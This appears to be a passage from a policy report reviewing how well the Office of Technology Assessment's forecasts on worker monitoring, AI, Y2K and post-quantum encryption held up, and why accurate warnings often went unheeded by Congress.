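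The Office of Technology Assessment also studied work at home and work sent abroad. For home working it concentrated on clerical staff, while the videotex study had forecast that programmers and analysts would work at home. The videotex study was closer to what happened. In 2023 about a third of employed Americans did some or all of their work at home on the days they worked, and graduates did so far more often than others. For work abroad, OTA looked mainly at data entry in low-wage countries. Call centres and programming later became larger businesses than data entry, partly because, as OTA had predicted, much data no longer needed typing.

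### Electronic monitoring of workers

On factory visits for its 1984 report, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) found that running a programmed machine could be boring when nothing went wrong and stressful when something did, because lost production was expensive. In some plants, managers also used the computers to monitor workers. OTA considered the effect on working conditions one of the most significant and neglected issues of automation.

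OTA returned to workplace monitoring in a separate study in 1987, when it estimated that employers used computers to evaluate about six million office workers. The computers counted keystrokes, timed telephone calls and recorded breaks. OTA found that American law did little to require fair treatment or even consultation, and it gave Congress options for legislation.

The practice has since spread well beyond clerical work. Scanners in Amazon's warehouses record how long a worker goes without handling a package, and some employers use software that takes screenshots of remote workers' computers. In 2022 the *New York Times* found that eight of the ten largest private employers in the United States tracked individual workers' productivity. OTA correctly identified the problem and the mechanism, but it was partly describing the present, since six million people were already affected. Bills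 to restrict monitoring failed in Congress in the early 1990s. Since 2022 New York has required employers to tell new staff about monitoring, but this requirement does not limit how closely a company may watch them.

### Artificial intelligence in 1985

OTA made AI one of four case studies in its 1985 report on information technology research. It found three kinds of product on sale: vision systems that inspected parts on assembly lines, programs that let people question a database in English, and expert systems, which imitated a specialist's judgement.

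Programmers built expert systems by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into if-then rules, which the program chained together to reach a conclusion. OTA's advisers thought this worked only for tasks that a person could teach to a beginner and that needed no common sense. A system also needed fewer than about 2,000 rules, or the computer would take too long. Four of the ten systems OTA listed were in routine use. A system built for one field was useless even in a closely related one, and it performed poorly if one critical piece of knowledge was missing.

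Market researchers expected annual AI sales to grow from at most $75 million in 1983 to between $2.5 billion and $8.5 billion by the early 1990s. OTA reported these figures but warned that people often exaggerated what AI could do. It wrote that governments and companies might abruptly withdraw their money if AI researchers failed to deliver quick results. Sales of specialised AI computers collapsed from 1987, many companies gave up their expert systems, and the Pentagon cut back its AI programme. Few of OTA's warnings did as well on the five tests. OTA got the problem, mechanism, timing and weight right, and had recommended steady support for basic research.

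### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan started a ten-year project in 1982 to build computers that could reason and converse. In *The Fifth Generation*, the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck warned that the United States had to be much more attentive to survive as a technological nation. COMPUTE! (1983), a magazine for home computer users, described the book as "more a call to arms" than a case for trade barriers.

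In response, Britain's Alvey Committee warned of a "major competitive threat", and the British government pledged $310 million for research. The Pentagon planned to spend $600 million over five years on driverless vehicles, assistants for pilots and systems to help commanders in battle, which would roughly quadruple federal spending on AI and related hardware.

OTA was calmer and thought Japan unlikely to achieve all its aims in the time allowed. It argued that these AI programmes needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule, whereas building an atomic bomb or landing on the Moon had mainly been engineering. Japan ended the project in the early 1990s without a commercially successful machine. The fear that Japan would take over computing was a false alarm, although some of the research money that the fear prompted was probably well spent. Strong foreign competition in AI did come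 later, from China, but OTA's comparison had concentrated on Japan, Britain and France.

### Learning from data

OTA treated machine learning as a research goal. It wrote that a program should ideally change its own procedures as it gained facts, but existing techniques could not support this. Its account of the field centred on how to write knowledge down in a form a computer could use. The hardest part was common sense, which children pick up from experience but nobody knew how to express as rules.

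Modern systems mostly avoid that problem because developers train a network's weights on examples instead of writing rules. A 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised an efficient way to do this, but the method needed far more data and computing power than researchers then had. In 2012 a network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs easily won an image-recognition contest, and companies began to invest heavily.

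OTA did not foresee this approach, but it was right about part of the hardware. It expected cheaper memory and chips that did many calculations at once to remove some of AI's limits, especially in vision. The 2012 network ran on two such chips, both graphics processors. The table shows AI's progress.

| Task | OTA's account in 1985 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Rough drafts that a human translator had to finish | Fluent text in many languages, though people still check important documents |
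| Speech | Continuous speech from any speaker, with a large vocabulary, was out of reach | An ordinary phone can transcribe it |
| Steering by sight | An experimental cart moved 3 to 5 metres an hour | Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities |
| Programming | Nobody knew when a computer would turn a general description into a working program | AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies |
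| Mathematical proof | Automatic checking of programs by proof was highly experimental | Proof checkers such as Lean verify long proofs, including some that AI has written |

According to OTA, few computer scientists doubted that machines would behave in ways people of the time would call intelligent "sometime in the next century". The prediction was correct, but too vague for a legislature to use.

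OTA gave much less space to the social effects of AI than to research funding. It mentioned the replacement of skilled workers, the danger of relying on systems that might fail, and the effect on how people see themselves. It also asked how much responsibility researchers bore for all this, and pointed out that nobody had a theory powerful enough to predict and control the behaviour of very complex programs. Developers of large AI models still lack such a theory, and have to discover much of what the models do by testing them.

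### The count

The count below gives equal weight to each problem discussed above. A prediction that a problem would not occur counts as a hit if it was correct and a miss if it was wrong. The Alvey Committee's warning about Japan is included because the committee advised a government, and it counts as a false alarm.

| Subject | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks and payments | **5:** dependence on large systems, fraud with card numbers, people shut out of payments, data leaving the home, news tailored to the reader | **2:** dominance by a few banks, the power of platforms funded by advertising | **1:** the end of free checking accounts |
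| Work | **5:** no mass unemployment in the short term, job losses in metalworking areas, slow gains from office computers, office work sent abroad, electronic monitoring | **1:** factory jobs lost to Chinese imports | **0** |
| AI | **2:** the withdrawal of money after exaggerated promises, the lack of a theory to predict complex programs | **1:** the rise of systems that learn from data, with the problems they bring | **1:** Japan's Fifth Generation project |
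| **Total** | **12** | **4** | **2** |

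## When did an early warning lead to preparation?

Governments prepared on a large scale for two computing problems. One was the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, in which programs that stored years as two digits would misread dates after 1999. The other is the threat that quantum computers will break much of the encryption that protects the internet. These computers use quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary machines.

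### Two missing digits

*Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, traces the fault to the 1950s and 1960s, when computer memory was so expensive that storing years without the "19" saved money. Programmers expected owners to replace their machines and software long before 2000. But many owners kept the old programs or copied the old date format into new ones.

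A program that stored years as two digits calculated the age of someone born in 1965 by subtracting 65 from the current year. In 1999 this gave 99 − 65 = 34, but in 2000 it gave 00 − 65 = −65. If the program had no room for a minus sign, it recorded 65, and a person of 35 could appear old enough for a pension. Other programs would sort January 2000 before December 1999, or treat a new licence as 99 years out of date.

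The two main repairs were to widen every year to four digits or to add a rule that, for example, 00 to 49 meant the 2000s and 50 to 99 the 1900s. The second was cheaper but only postponed the problem. In January 2020, unpatched copies of Splunk, a program for analysing computer records, stopped recognising two-digit years. Either repair was simple on one line of code, but programmers had to find every date in millions of lines and then test that systems could still exchange data correctly.

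The early warnings about the Year 2000 problem came from programmers rather than from a foresight body. Bob Bemer, who had worked at IBM, published one in 1971 and another in 1979. The National Bureau of Standards had made the problem worse in 1968 by adopting a federal format for exchanging dates that had a two-digit year. Jerome and Marilyn Murray published a book on the problem in 1984. The Social Security Administration ran into it in 1989, when a program that scheduled repayments could not handle dates after 1999, and started repairs early. Most other agencies did little, even after the trade paper *Computerworld* published a widely read article by the consultant Peter de Jager, "Doomsday 2000", in 1993.

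Anyone could predict when the year 2000 problem would occur, but it was hard to judge how serious it would be, because nobody in 1971 could know how many of the programs then running would still matter in 2000.

### The turn after 1996

Congress held its first hearing on Y2K in April 1996, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000). Stephen Horn chaired the hearing, and his House subcommittee began to give agencies letter grades. The Department of Energy later reported that the grades caught its senior managers' attention. Congressional committees held more than 100 Y2K hearings within four years.

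In February 1997 GAO put Y2K on its list of high-risk problems and issued a draft guide that divided the work into stages: making managers aware, listing and ranking systems, repairing them, testing them and putting them back into service. Later guides covered testing, contingency plans and what to do on the day of the changeover. GAO also issued more than 160 reports and testimonies on particular agencies' progress.

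The President's budget office collected figures from agencies every quarter and sorted the agencies into three tiers by progress. It warned those in the bottom tier not to expect money for other new computer systems. In February 1998 President Clinton set up a council on the Year 2000 problem. Its chairman, John Koskinen, oversaw the agencies' work and dealt with states, companies and foreign governments. Clinton made each agency head responsible for giving the work the highest priority.

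Anne Reed, chief information officer at the Agriculture Department, said in Nextgov's *Lessons learned* (2000) that managers responded because they realised that programmes would stop without their attention and that they would be held responsible.

The federal government had less control over companies. In 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem complained of "extreme reluctance" in some sectors to reveal how ready they were. Many companies feared that honest statements would be used against them in lawsuits. The Securities and Exchange Commission had told public companies in 1998 to disclose their progress, costs and risks. In October of that year, Congress passed a law giving good-faith statements about readiness some protection in court.

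Congress also provided $3.35 billion in emergency money that month. The federal government spent about $8.5 billion on Y2K, and the Commerce Department estimated that the whole country spent around $100 billion. In May 1997 agencies reported that 21 per cent of their most important systems were ready, and by December 1999 they reported 99.9 per cent.

Even the people in charge did not know how serious Y2K would be. In June 1998, Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate's Y2K committee, said it might be "a bump in the road" or might set off a world recession. His remarks opened FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*.

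### Was the spending needed?

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Bennett's committee subtitled its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), "Crisis Averted", but sceptics thought there had never been a crisis.

The best evidence for critics of the Y2K repair effort comes from countries that prepared late or spent little, such as Italy, Russia and South Korea. In late 1999 the US State Department was worried enough to let non-essential embassy staff leave Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Moldova, but the power stayed on in those countries too. Many small American firms had also said in surveys that they would wait and see, and no wave of failures followed. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that for most systems it would have been better to fix faults as they appeared.

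Defenders of the spending have several replies:

- Late starters got much of their protection from others. A Russian or Italian company that used American software could install the supplier's repaired version, and national coordinators shared what they had learned through the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations had created.
- Many of these countries depended less on large, old, custom-built programs, so they had less to repair.
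- Some failures stayed hidden. Bennett told the Senate that there had been more trouble abroad than the press reported, because people were embarrassed, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.
- Real failures did occur in systems that people had missed or had repaired badly.

The third reply is weak, since a failure that an organisation can hide is probably not a disaster. The fourth is much stronger. GAO recorded that the Defense Department lost the use of a satellite intelligence system for several hours and did not fully restore it until 3 January. A wind-shear warning system failed at eight airport sites for about two hours, which could have mattered in bad weather. In Sheffield, England, the subtraction error made a hospital computer miscalculate the ages of pregnant women. Nobody noticed for months, and staff wrongly told more than 150 of the women that they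 had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

One of GAO's cases allows a rough comparison between people who prepared and people who did not. By mid-February 2000, 872 doctors' offices and other submitters had sent Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, at least 50,475 claims for treatment supposedly given in 1900 or 2099. Most came from providers that had not upgraded their software. Medicare's contractors returned the claims, and the providers had to send them again. Waiting for the fault was therefore a reasonable choice for a small office, but partly because Medicare had repaired its own systems and could catch and reject the impossible dates.

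The foreign evidence is most relevant to power stations, lifts and other equipment with built-in chips, because countries bought much of that equipment from the same makers. It worked almost everywhere, so much of the money spent on checking it was probably wasted. The evidence is much less relevant to large payment systems written for one agency, which had no equivalent in Italy or Russia. Repairing those systems was probably worth the cost. The Y2K warning was therefore right about old administrative programs but mostly a false alarm about the collapse of basic services.

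### Encryption and the quantum computer

Two computers can set up a secret key over an open line, without already sharing a secret, because some calculations are easy to do but very hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is fast, but an ordinary computer would take impractically long to recover them from the product. RSA, one of the main encryption methods on the internet, relies on this. Another family of methods relies on similar calculations with points on elliptic curves. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could reverse both kinds of calculation quickly.

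No quantum computer that can break today's encryption is known to exist. In late 2024 some experts expected one within 10 to 20 years, according to GAO's *Quantum Cybersecurity Strategy*. Governments still have a reason to act early, because a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them once the machine arrives. The cryptographer Michele Mosca worked out the deadline by adding *x*, the number of years that data must stay secret, to *y*, the years needed to replace the encryption. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, the years until the quantum computer arrives, some secrets will come out. For example, if data must stay secret for ten years, replacement takes eight years and the machine arrives in fifteen, everything sent in the last three years before the switch is complete will become readable before its ten years are up.

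In August 2015 the NSA announced plans to move to encryption that could resist quantum computers. It advised agencies and suppliers that had not yet adopted elliptic curves to save their money for the next change. The timing puzzled cryptographers, since quantum computers were still tiny. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes reviewed the possible explanations that year, including the theory that the NSA had secretly found a weakness in elliptic curves.

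NIST, the government's standards agency, ran the search for replacements in the open, as it had when it chose a new cipher in 2000. It called for proposals in December 2016 and accepted 69 for the first round. Researchers everywhere then tried to break them. In 2022 one of them defeated Rainbow, which had reached the final round, with a weekend's work on a laptop, and two others broke a candidate called SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024:

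- ML-KEM is for key establishment, in which two computers agree on a secret key.
- ML-DSA is for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program.
- SLH-DSA is also for signatures, but is slower and bulkier. It relies on different mathematics, so it can serve as a fallback if the other two fail.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position in such a lattice is very hard.

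The United States set deadlines to go with the standards. According to PolicyRisk's summary, a 2022 law required agencies to list the systems that a quantum computer could break and plan to replace their encryption. President Trump's Executive Order 14412 of June 2026 gave each agency 30 days to name an official to lead the work (Federal Register, 2026). It also told the NSA to report to the President every year on classified and military systems until they had all switched encryption.

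| Who must switch, or has promised to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Suppliers of new equipment for national security systems | 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, for their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google, for its own systems | 2029 |
| Civilian agencies' most important systems, for key establishment | End of 2030 |
| Federal contractors, under a planned rule | End of 2030 |
| Civilian agencies' most important systems, for signatures | End of 2031 |
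| Remaining civilian federal systems | 2035 |

The June order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030 for only the most important systems. The rest have until 2035 under the budget office's instructions, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), which went to agencies two days after the order. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) overstates the change by describing it as a move of the whole federal deadline to 2030.

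### The weaknesses found in 2026

The first serious damage to the old encryption seems to have come from AI instead. On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other federal offices announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but called on industry and government to upgrade quickly. The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

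Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics of the algorithms, so they have always been there and a software patch cannot remove them. The companies did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret.

Outsiders have had to guess what prompted the NSA advisory. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) compared the agency's earlier advice with the list of algorithms it now wants removed, and concluded that the common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He considered RSA a possible stopgap. His conclusion is an inference, but it deserves attention because he maintains widely used encryption software. The experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*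 (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence as of 3 December that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too advised switching quickly.

Some confusion came from a separate set of results, AI-written research that Anthropic had published on 30 November about lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Anthropic described no practical attack but said it was somewhat less confident in that mathematics for the long run. NIST (2026) assessed the research and "remains confident" in its standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST's statement appears to cover only the published work. The assurance that the secret findings do not weaken the new standards comes mainly from the two companies that made those findings.

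The 2015 warning was right that the old public-key encryption needs replacing, but at best incomplete about what would break it. A quantum computer was expected to do this, probably in the 2030s. The preparation is still useful because the new standards use different mathematics. If NIST had waited until December 2026 to call for proposals and then taken as long as it did, it would have published its first standards in August 2034.

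### How much of the switch is complete

Post-quantum encryption is more widely supported by visitors' browsers than by origin servers, the computers that host websites. Cloudflare carries traffic between the two for a large share of the world's websites. *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security* (2026), published by Cloudflare, gives figures for both sides. On the visitor's side, support rose from under 3 per cent at the start of 2024 to over 60 per cent in February 2026. Only about 10 per cent of the origin servers Cloudflare tested supported it, up from less than 1 per cent a year earlier. A page sent to a reader with post-quantum encryption may therefore still have travelled from the origin server to Cloudflare under the old encryption.

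TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) gives a later count, which includes automated traffic. It reports that 57 per cent of requests to Cloudflare used the new encryption in the third quarter of 2026, up from 32 per cent a year before. Browsers adopted it quickly because a few browser makers could switch it on for everyone in a routine update. Most of these connections combine an elliptic curve with ML-KEM, and an attacker has to break both, so they should stay private even if Valsorda is right. But this combination protects only key establishment, and signatures still mostly use the old methods.

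A comparable percentage for the federal government is hard to find. Agencies' plans were due on 22 October 2026, and the budget office's timetable gives them until 2027 to finish their inventories. According to experts in FedTech's *Agencies Question Security Protocols Amid Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), many agencies could not confidently say what cryptography protected their systems. Rosa Underwood of the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Agencies Go Beyond Planning as Post-Quantum Deadlines Near* that some agencies were not prepared at all. By this measure, the government in 2026 resembles that of 1997, when it was still counting its old programs.

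### What the two efforts share

| | Year 2000 | Quantum computers |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Known exactly | Assumed, then written into orders as 2030 and 2031 |
| Owner | The head of each agency | A named official in each agency |
| Remedy | Known from the start | Standards since 2024 |
| Measurement | Quarterly figures and public grades | Daily figures for the web, much weaker ones for agencies |

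These two cases were chosen because governments prepared, so they cannot prove which of these features mattered, but ordinary information security offers a useful comparison. GAO put it on its high-risk list in February 1997, along with Y2K. Agencies had people responsible for it too, and the Computer Security Act already required them to write plans. Yet information security is still on the list, while Bennett could disband his Y2K committee in early 2000. Unlike Y2K, ordinary security had no date on which failure would become obvious and no point at which anyone could declare the work finished.

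That suggests the fixed date was a large part of why people prepared for Y2K, and that a government can partly recreate its effect by setting a deadline. However, an artificial deadline is easier to move, and someone has to track progress towards it. In 2024 GAO criticised the quantum strategy for incomplete milestones and a lack of performance measures (The Quantum Insider, *GAO Warns of Quantum Threat to U.S. Cybersecurity*, 2024). The 2026 order set firmer milestones, but there is nothing yet as blunt as Horn's report cards.

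The two problems also differ in how visible a failure is. A pensioner who gets no cheque complains the same week, but someone whose messages a foreign agency recorded in 2020 and decrypts in 2032 may never find out. A manager who falls behind on encryption therefore runs little risk of blame.

Secrecy is the other large difference. Y2K involved no attackers, and every company that published its repairs made the next company's job easier. Explaining an encryption weakness helps attackers, but owners who do not know which algorithm has failed cannot tell what to replace first. Soghoian fears a rushed upgrade without the years of planning and testing that Y2K had. He also relays a Reuters report of 6 December that NSA had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and wanted a "first look" at the findings of any work that resumed. NSA still has the conflict of interest that OTA described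 in 1987, which gives it its own reasons to decide how much others should know.

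## Why did accurate warnings so often bring no preparation?

Y2K and the quantum threat drew an unusually large response, but Congress also acted on other warnings. Within six years of OTA's 1986 reports, it had passed laws on electronic mail, computer security, file matching and home taping. The table sorts twelve largely accurate warnings by the main federal response in the following years.

| Response | Warnings |
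|---|---|
| No action | Electronic monitoring of workers; hidden video cameras |
| Partial action | Matching of government files; companies' files on their customers; insecure federal computers; altered images |
| Action that soon went out of date | Home copying of music; privacy of electronic mail |
| Deliberate waiting | Works made by computers; copying works into computers; the limits of copyright in software; access in place of ownership |

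The table leaves out jobs and payments because so many older programmes already covered them that it is hard to say what counts as a response. Some placements are debatable. For example, companies' files could go in the top row because Congress never passed a general law about them, although it did protect a few kinds of record. The bottom row includes only cases where someone gave written reasons for waiting, as CONTU did for computer programs in 1978.

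How a warning is rated also depends on when it is judged. According to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), staff who reviewed its work in 1993 knew of several laws that Congress had passed about five years after an OTA report and that showed many signs of its influence. In 1991, anyone judging the 1986 warning about home copying would have put it in the top row.

Only two of the twelve warnings brought no action. Congress often dealt with only part of a problem or wrote a rule that soon no longer suited the problem, and this is harder to explain.

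### Too early to know, too late to change

The best-known explanation is the dilemma of control, which the British scholar David Collingridge set out in 1980. While a technology is new, governments can still control it, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

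In all twelve cases, somebody foresaw the problem and said so in print. Collingridge's most famous sentence, which appears in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and taken literally it cannot explain any of these cases. But a legislature needs more detail to write a rule than a foresight body needs to give a warning. In its 1986 study of intellectual property, OTA earned 8 of 9 points for naming problems but only about 5 for their mechanism or timing, and the laws that followed went wrong in much the same places. The home taping law left out computers, the law on altered artworks did nothing for people in faked pictures, and the electronic mail law did not account for messages being stored for years.

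The other half of the dilemma, that late changes are difficult, applies to file matching and companies' files. By 1986 federal agencies were matching files routinely and expected savings from it. Whole industries later came to depend on customer data. Even the outdated rule on stored mail gained defenders. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which cannot obtain criminal warrants, objected to a bill that would have required them.

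*Social Control of Technological Risks* tests the dilemma against about forty years of environmental and safety regulation. It concludes that the tension is real, but that the extreme version, in which adequate control is impossible, is wrong. Regulators mostly caught up when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as when a new kind of factory emitted chemicals that scientists already understood. They did worse when the cause of harm was new, when the harm depended heavily on how people responded to the technology, or when the technology was diffuse and loosely defined.

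Much of computing belongs in those harder groups. File matching was easier, because officials had misused paper files long before they had computers, and Congress passed a law on it two years after OTA's report. Congress did not create a data inspectorate, but ignorance was not the reason, since Sweden had set one up in 1973, the year the American advisory committee proposed its five principles.

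Some of the ignorance is also avoidable. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argue that facial recognition and deepfakes surprised governments even though researchers had been working on the underlying technologies for more than a decade. They blame governments' habit of consulting experts only when a question comes up, and want governments to measure AI systems continuously. The history of file matching supports their argument. OTA counted the government's matches once, and Congress later abolished the reports that would have kept the count up to date.

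Collingridge did not think control was hopeless. Genus and Stirling complain that people cite his dilemma far more often than his remedies. He advised governments to prefer decisions they could correct cheaply, to keep several technical options open, and to avoid depending on a few very large installations. He also thought that experience with similar decisions could prevent big mistakes before anyone knew much about the technology. The 1998 copyright act follows some of this advice, since officials reconsider its exemptions every three years, but Congress included no such review in the 1986 rule on stored mail.

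### A certain cost against a possible loss

Preparation costs money now, while the harm may come at an unknown date or not at all. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that the benefits of an innovation usually go to identifiable people, whereas its harms tend to be "unanticipated, diffuse, delayed, and collective".

The difficulty of showing results from prevention is a good explanation for why warnings about federal computer security brought so little preparation. A manager who bought a faster machine in 1985 could show results that year, but one who bought security might only have prevented a loss that nobody would hear about. The same explanation fits workplace monitoring poorly, because monitoring already affected six million office workers when OTA reported on it.

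Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, then both at Harvard Business School, built a wider theory on this imbalance in *Predictable Surprises* (2004). A predictable surprise is a disaster that catches leaders unprepared although they had the information they needed to expect it. The book's main examples are the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the collapse of the energy company Enron. Such cases, in their account, share six features:

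- Leaders know that a problem exists and will not solve itself.
- People in the organisation can see it getting worse.
- Fixing it costs a good deal now and pays off later.
- The cost is certain, while the reward is only the avoidance of an uncertain, though probably larger, loss.
- People prefer to leave things as they are.
- A small, vocal group benefits from inaction.

Most of these features were present before intruders took background-check records from the Office of Personnel Management. The agency's inspector general had reported security weaknesses for years, and fixing them was expensive. The sixth feature is hard to find in this case, because hardly anyone other than the intruders gained from the poor security.

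The theory fits copyright less well. In 1967 the publishers expected a disaster and the computer users did not, so Congress had no agreed problem to neglect. Y2K had most of the six features until 1996, but agencies then repaired their programs. The list describes situations where neglect is likely, but anyone using it to predict neglect would have been wrong about Y2K.

### Owners and opponents

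Another possible reason is that nobody had the job of preparing. OTA made a version of this argument in 1994, pointing out that no single organisation was responsible for the security of a network of networks.

In three of the twelve cases, either no one was responsible for the problem or the responsible office had a conflicting interest. The President's budget office oversaw the Privacy Act, but it also wanted the savings from file matching. No federal office had general responsibility for overseeing companies' files on their customers. After the copyright commission CONTU dissolved, no official was assigned to monitor how computers were changing authorship.

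Some warnings brought little preparation even when an agency was responsible for the problem. In 1987, Congress made the National Bureau of Standards responsible for the security of civilian computers but did not give it the money to do the work. The Copyright Office was clearly responsible for questions about copying, yet it recommended waiting.

Organised opposition explains more of the cases. The standard account is the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which argues that a few firms that each stand to lose a great deal will organise more readily than millions of people who each stand to lose a little. Business groups opposed the bills on workplace monitoring in the early 1990s, and the bills failed. Companies that traded in customer data had trade associations, while most of their customers did not know the files existed.

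The fight over copying works into computers was different because both sides had organised. In July 1967 Senator McClellan's subcommittee brought together about 150 representatives of authors, publishers, librarians, teachers, computer users and government agencies. CONTU recorded that they unanimously supported a study commission. In hearings that spring, witnesses had disagreed about input and output, and about whether programs should have copyright at all. A commission was the one proposal that required no concessions from any of them. McClellan may well have been right that Congress lacked the information to decide, but each side could also block a rule it disliked.

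Organised interests can block laws, but they can also get them passed, as companies and civil liberties groups did with the 1986 act on electronic mail. Home taping was an intermediate case. The industries agreed on a bargain in 1991 and Congress enacted it the next year, but reaching agreement meant limiting the law to a few machines.

### Waiting for the right moment

John Kingdon, a political scientist, tried to explain why Congress takes up a subject at one time and not another. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on 247 interviews with people involved in federal health and transport policy. He described three processes that run mostly independently. Officials come to see some condition as a problem, often because of a crisis or a striking number. Specialists develop remedies, sometimes years before anyone wants them. Elections, changes of personnel and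 shifts in public mood alter what politicians will support. A law becomes likely when a problem, a remedy and a favourable moment come together, and someone is ready to connect them. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window.

In September 1987 a Washington weekly printed a list of films rented by Robert Bork, President Reagan's nominee to the Supreme Court. Members of Congress rented films too, and in 1988, about a year later, they passed a law to protect video rental records. The law did not cover most of the other files that companies kept. On computer security, Representative Glickman already had a bill when John Poindexter's 1986 policy angered both Congress and the database companies. Deepfakes had been in the news since 2017, but Congress did not pass its law on intimate images until 2025, after teenage victims had campaigned for one and the First Lady had taken up their cause.

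Kingdon's account suggests that timing was a practical difficulty for OTA. The 1993 staff review put the average time for a full report at 24 months, the length of a Congress. A committee that requested a study in its first week might not receive it until that Congress was ending. But a report that missed one policy window could still supply a remedy when the next one opened, which may be how OTA influenced laws passed five years later.

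The account is too easy to apply afterwards. One can always say that Congress never acted on hidden cameras because no window opened, but this adds little to the fact that no law passed.

### Russell Peterson's list

OTA also had difficulty choosing what to warn about. Its founders had intended an advisory council of outside experts to suggest subjects, but according to Kunkle, the board chose the first one without the council. Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the board, wanted a study of generic drugs to settle an argument in his health subcommittee. The council was not due to meet for another month. Senator Ernest Hollings called the idea of waiting "ridiculous", and the board went ahead. The council's chairman, Harold Brown, resigned in 1975 as its role shrank.

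Peterson tried to restore the early-warning function after he became director in January 1978. His staff asked more than 5,000 people to name the most important technological issues, according to OTA (1979). They received 1,530 suggestions, added 2,875 from published works, and narrowed these to 30 ranked topics. The criteria included whether a study would provide foresight and whether Congress was interested. Water supply ranked first, and "Impact of Microprocessing on Society" ranked ninth. Peterson noted that until then nearly all requests had come from committees.

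Peterson resigned in March 1979. Peter Blair says committee chairs on the board saw the list as competition for their own requests, which agrees with Kunkle's explanation. The Heritage Foundation's *Reassessing the Office of Technology* reports similar complaints that Peterson's OTA concentrated on long-range studies and neglected the committees. Under his predecessor, members had complained of too many short studies. An encyclopedia article, *Office of Technology Assessment*, says Peterson's plans were truer to the original idea of technology assessment but overlooked the office's other purpose.

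Documents from the time make the resistance look less simple. In the newsletter OTA (1978), Kennedy called the list "the most important work OTA has done to date", and the board's vice chairman, Larry Winn, called the process a significant milestone. That October, the board approved six of the listed topics, including the impacts of telecommunications. In OTA's *Annual Report to the Congress for 1979* (1980), Senator Ted Stevens, the new vice chairman, described a "tumultuous year" with a budget crisis and a backlog of old assessments but did not mention the list.

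The praise is weak evidence, because politicians rarely attack an office in its own newsletter, but the six approvals were real. Board members most likely liked looking ahead in principle but objected when it used staff time that their committees wanted. OTA already had 24 assessments in progress in October 1978. One of them, on the effects of national information systems, was due in April 1979 and appears to be the general study of computing that OTA published in September 1981. OTA does not seem to have published a study under the ninth topic's title, although its later reports on factories and offices dealt with some of the same issues.

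Peterson's successor, John Gibbons, began an annual survey of what committees needed. Roger Herdman, who took over when Gibbons left in 1993, said in The Scientist's *Internal Problems Confront OTA* that the office wanted to be ahead but could not afford "to be looking ahead 10 or 20 years". OTA had warned about private copying in 1986, 13 years before Napster, and testified on mass surveillance in 1985, 28 years before Snowden's disclosures.

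Working for committees narrowed what OTA studied. Its privacy work largely left out private databases and intelligence agencies because the committees had asked about other things. But the committees that requested studies also had the power to act on them. Committees had requested the studies behind the laws on file matching and home taping. In an example from outside computing, Blair told Statecraft that OTA examined whether the electricity system could withstand more competition, partly in anticipation of the question and partly because committees had informally urged it to. John Dingell, the House chairman caught between the utilities and their critics, was grateful for the answer.

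### Options without a trigger

OTA usually gave Congress options and left the choice to its members. The 1993 staff review found that about eight of eighteen reports contained little or no analysis of their options, such as what each would cost or whether it would work. Project directors said they usually developed options by brainstorming with staff or by "sitting and thinking". Reports that began with a known problem also had better policy analysis than those that began with a technology. Only five began with a technology, so the difference may mean little, but the reviewers suggested that current problems may be easier to analyse than future ones.

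A lack of firm advice does not seem to have been decisive. Despite OTA's reputation for avoiding recommendations, the reviewers found explicit or implicit ones in seven of the eighteen reports. On file matching, OTA gave Congress only a list of options, and Congress soon used it to write a law, which suggests that options can be enough when a committee already wants to legislate.

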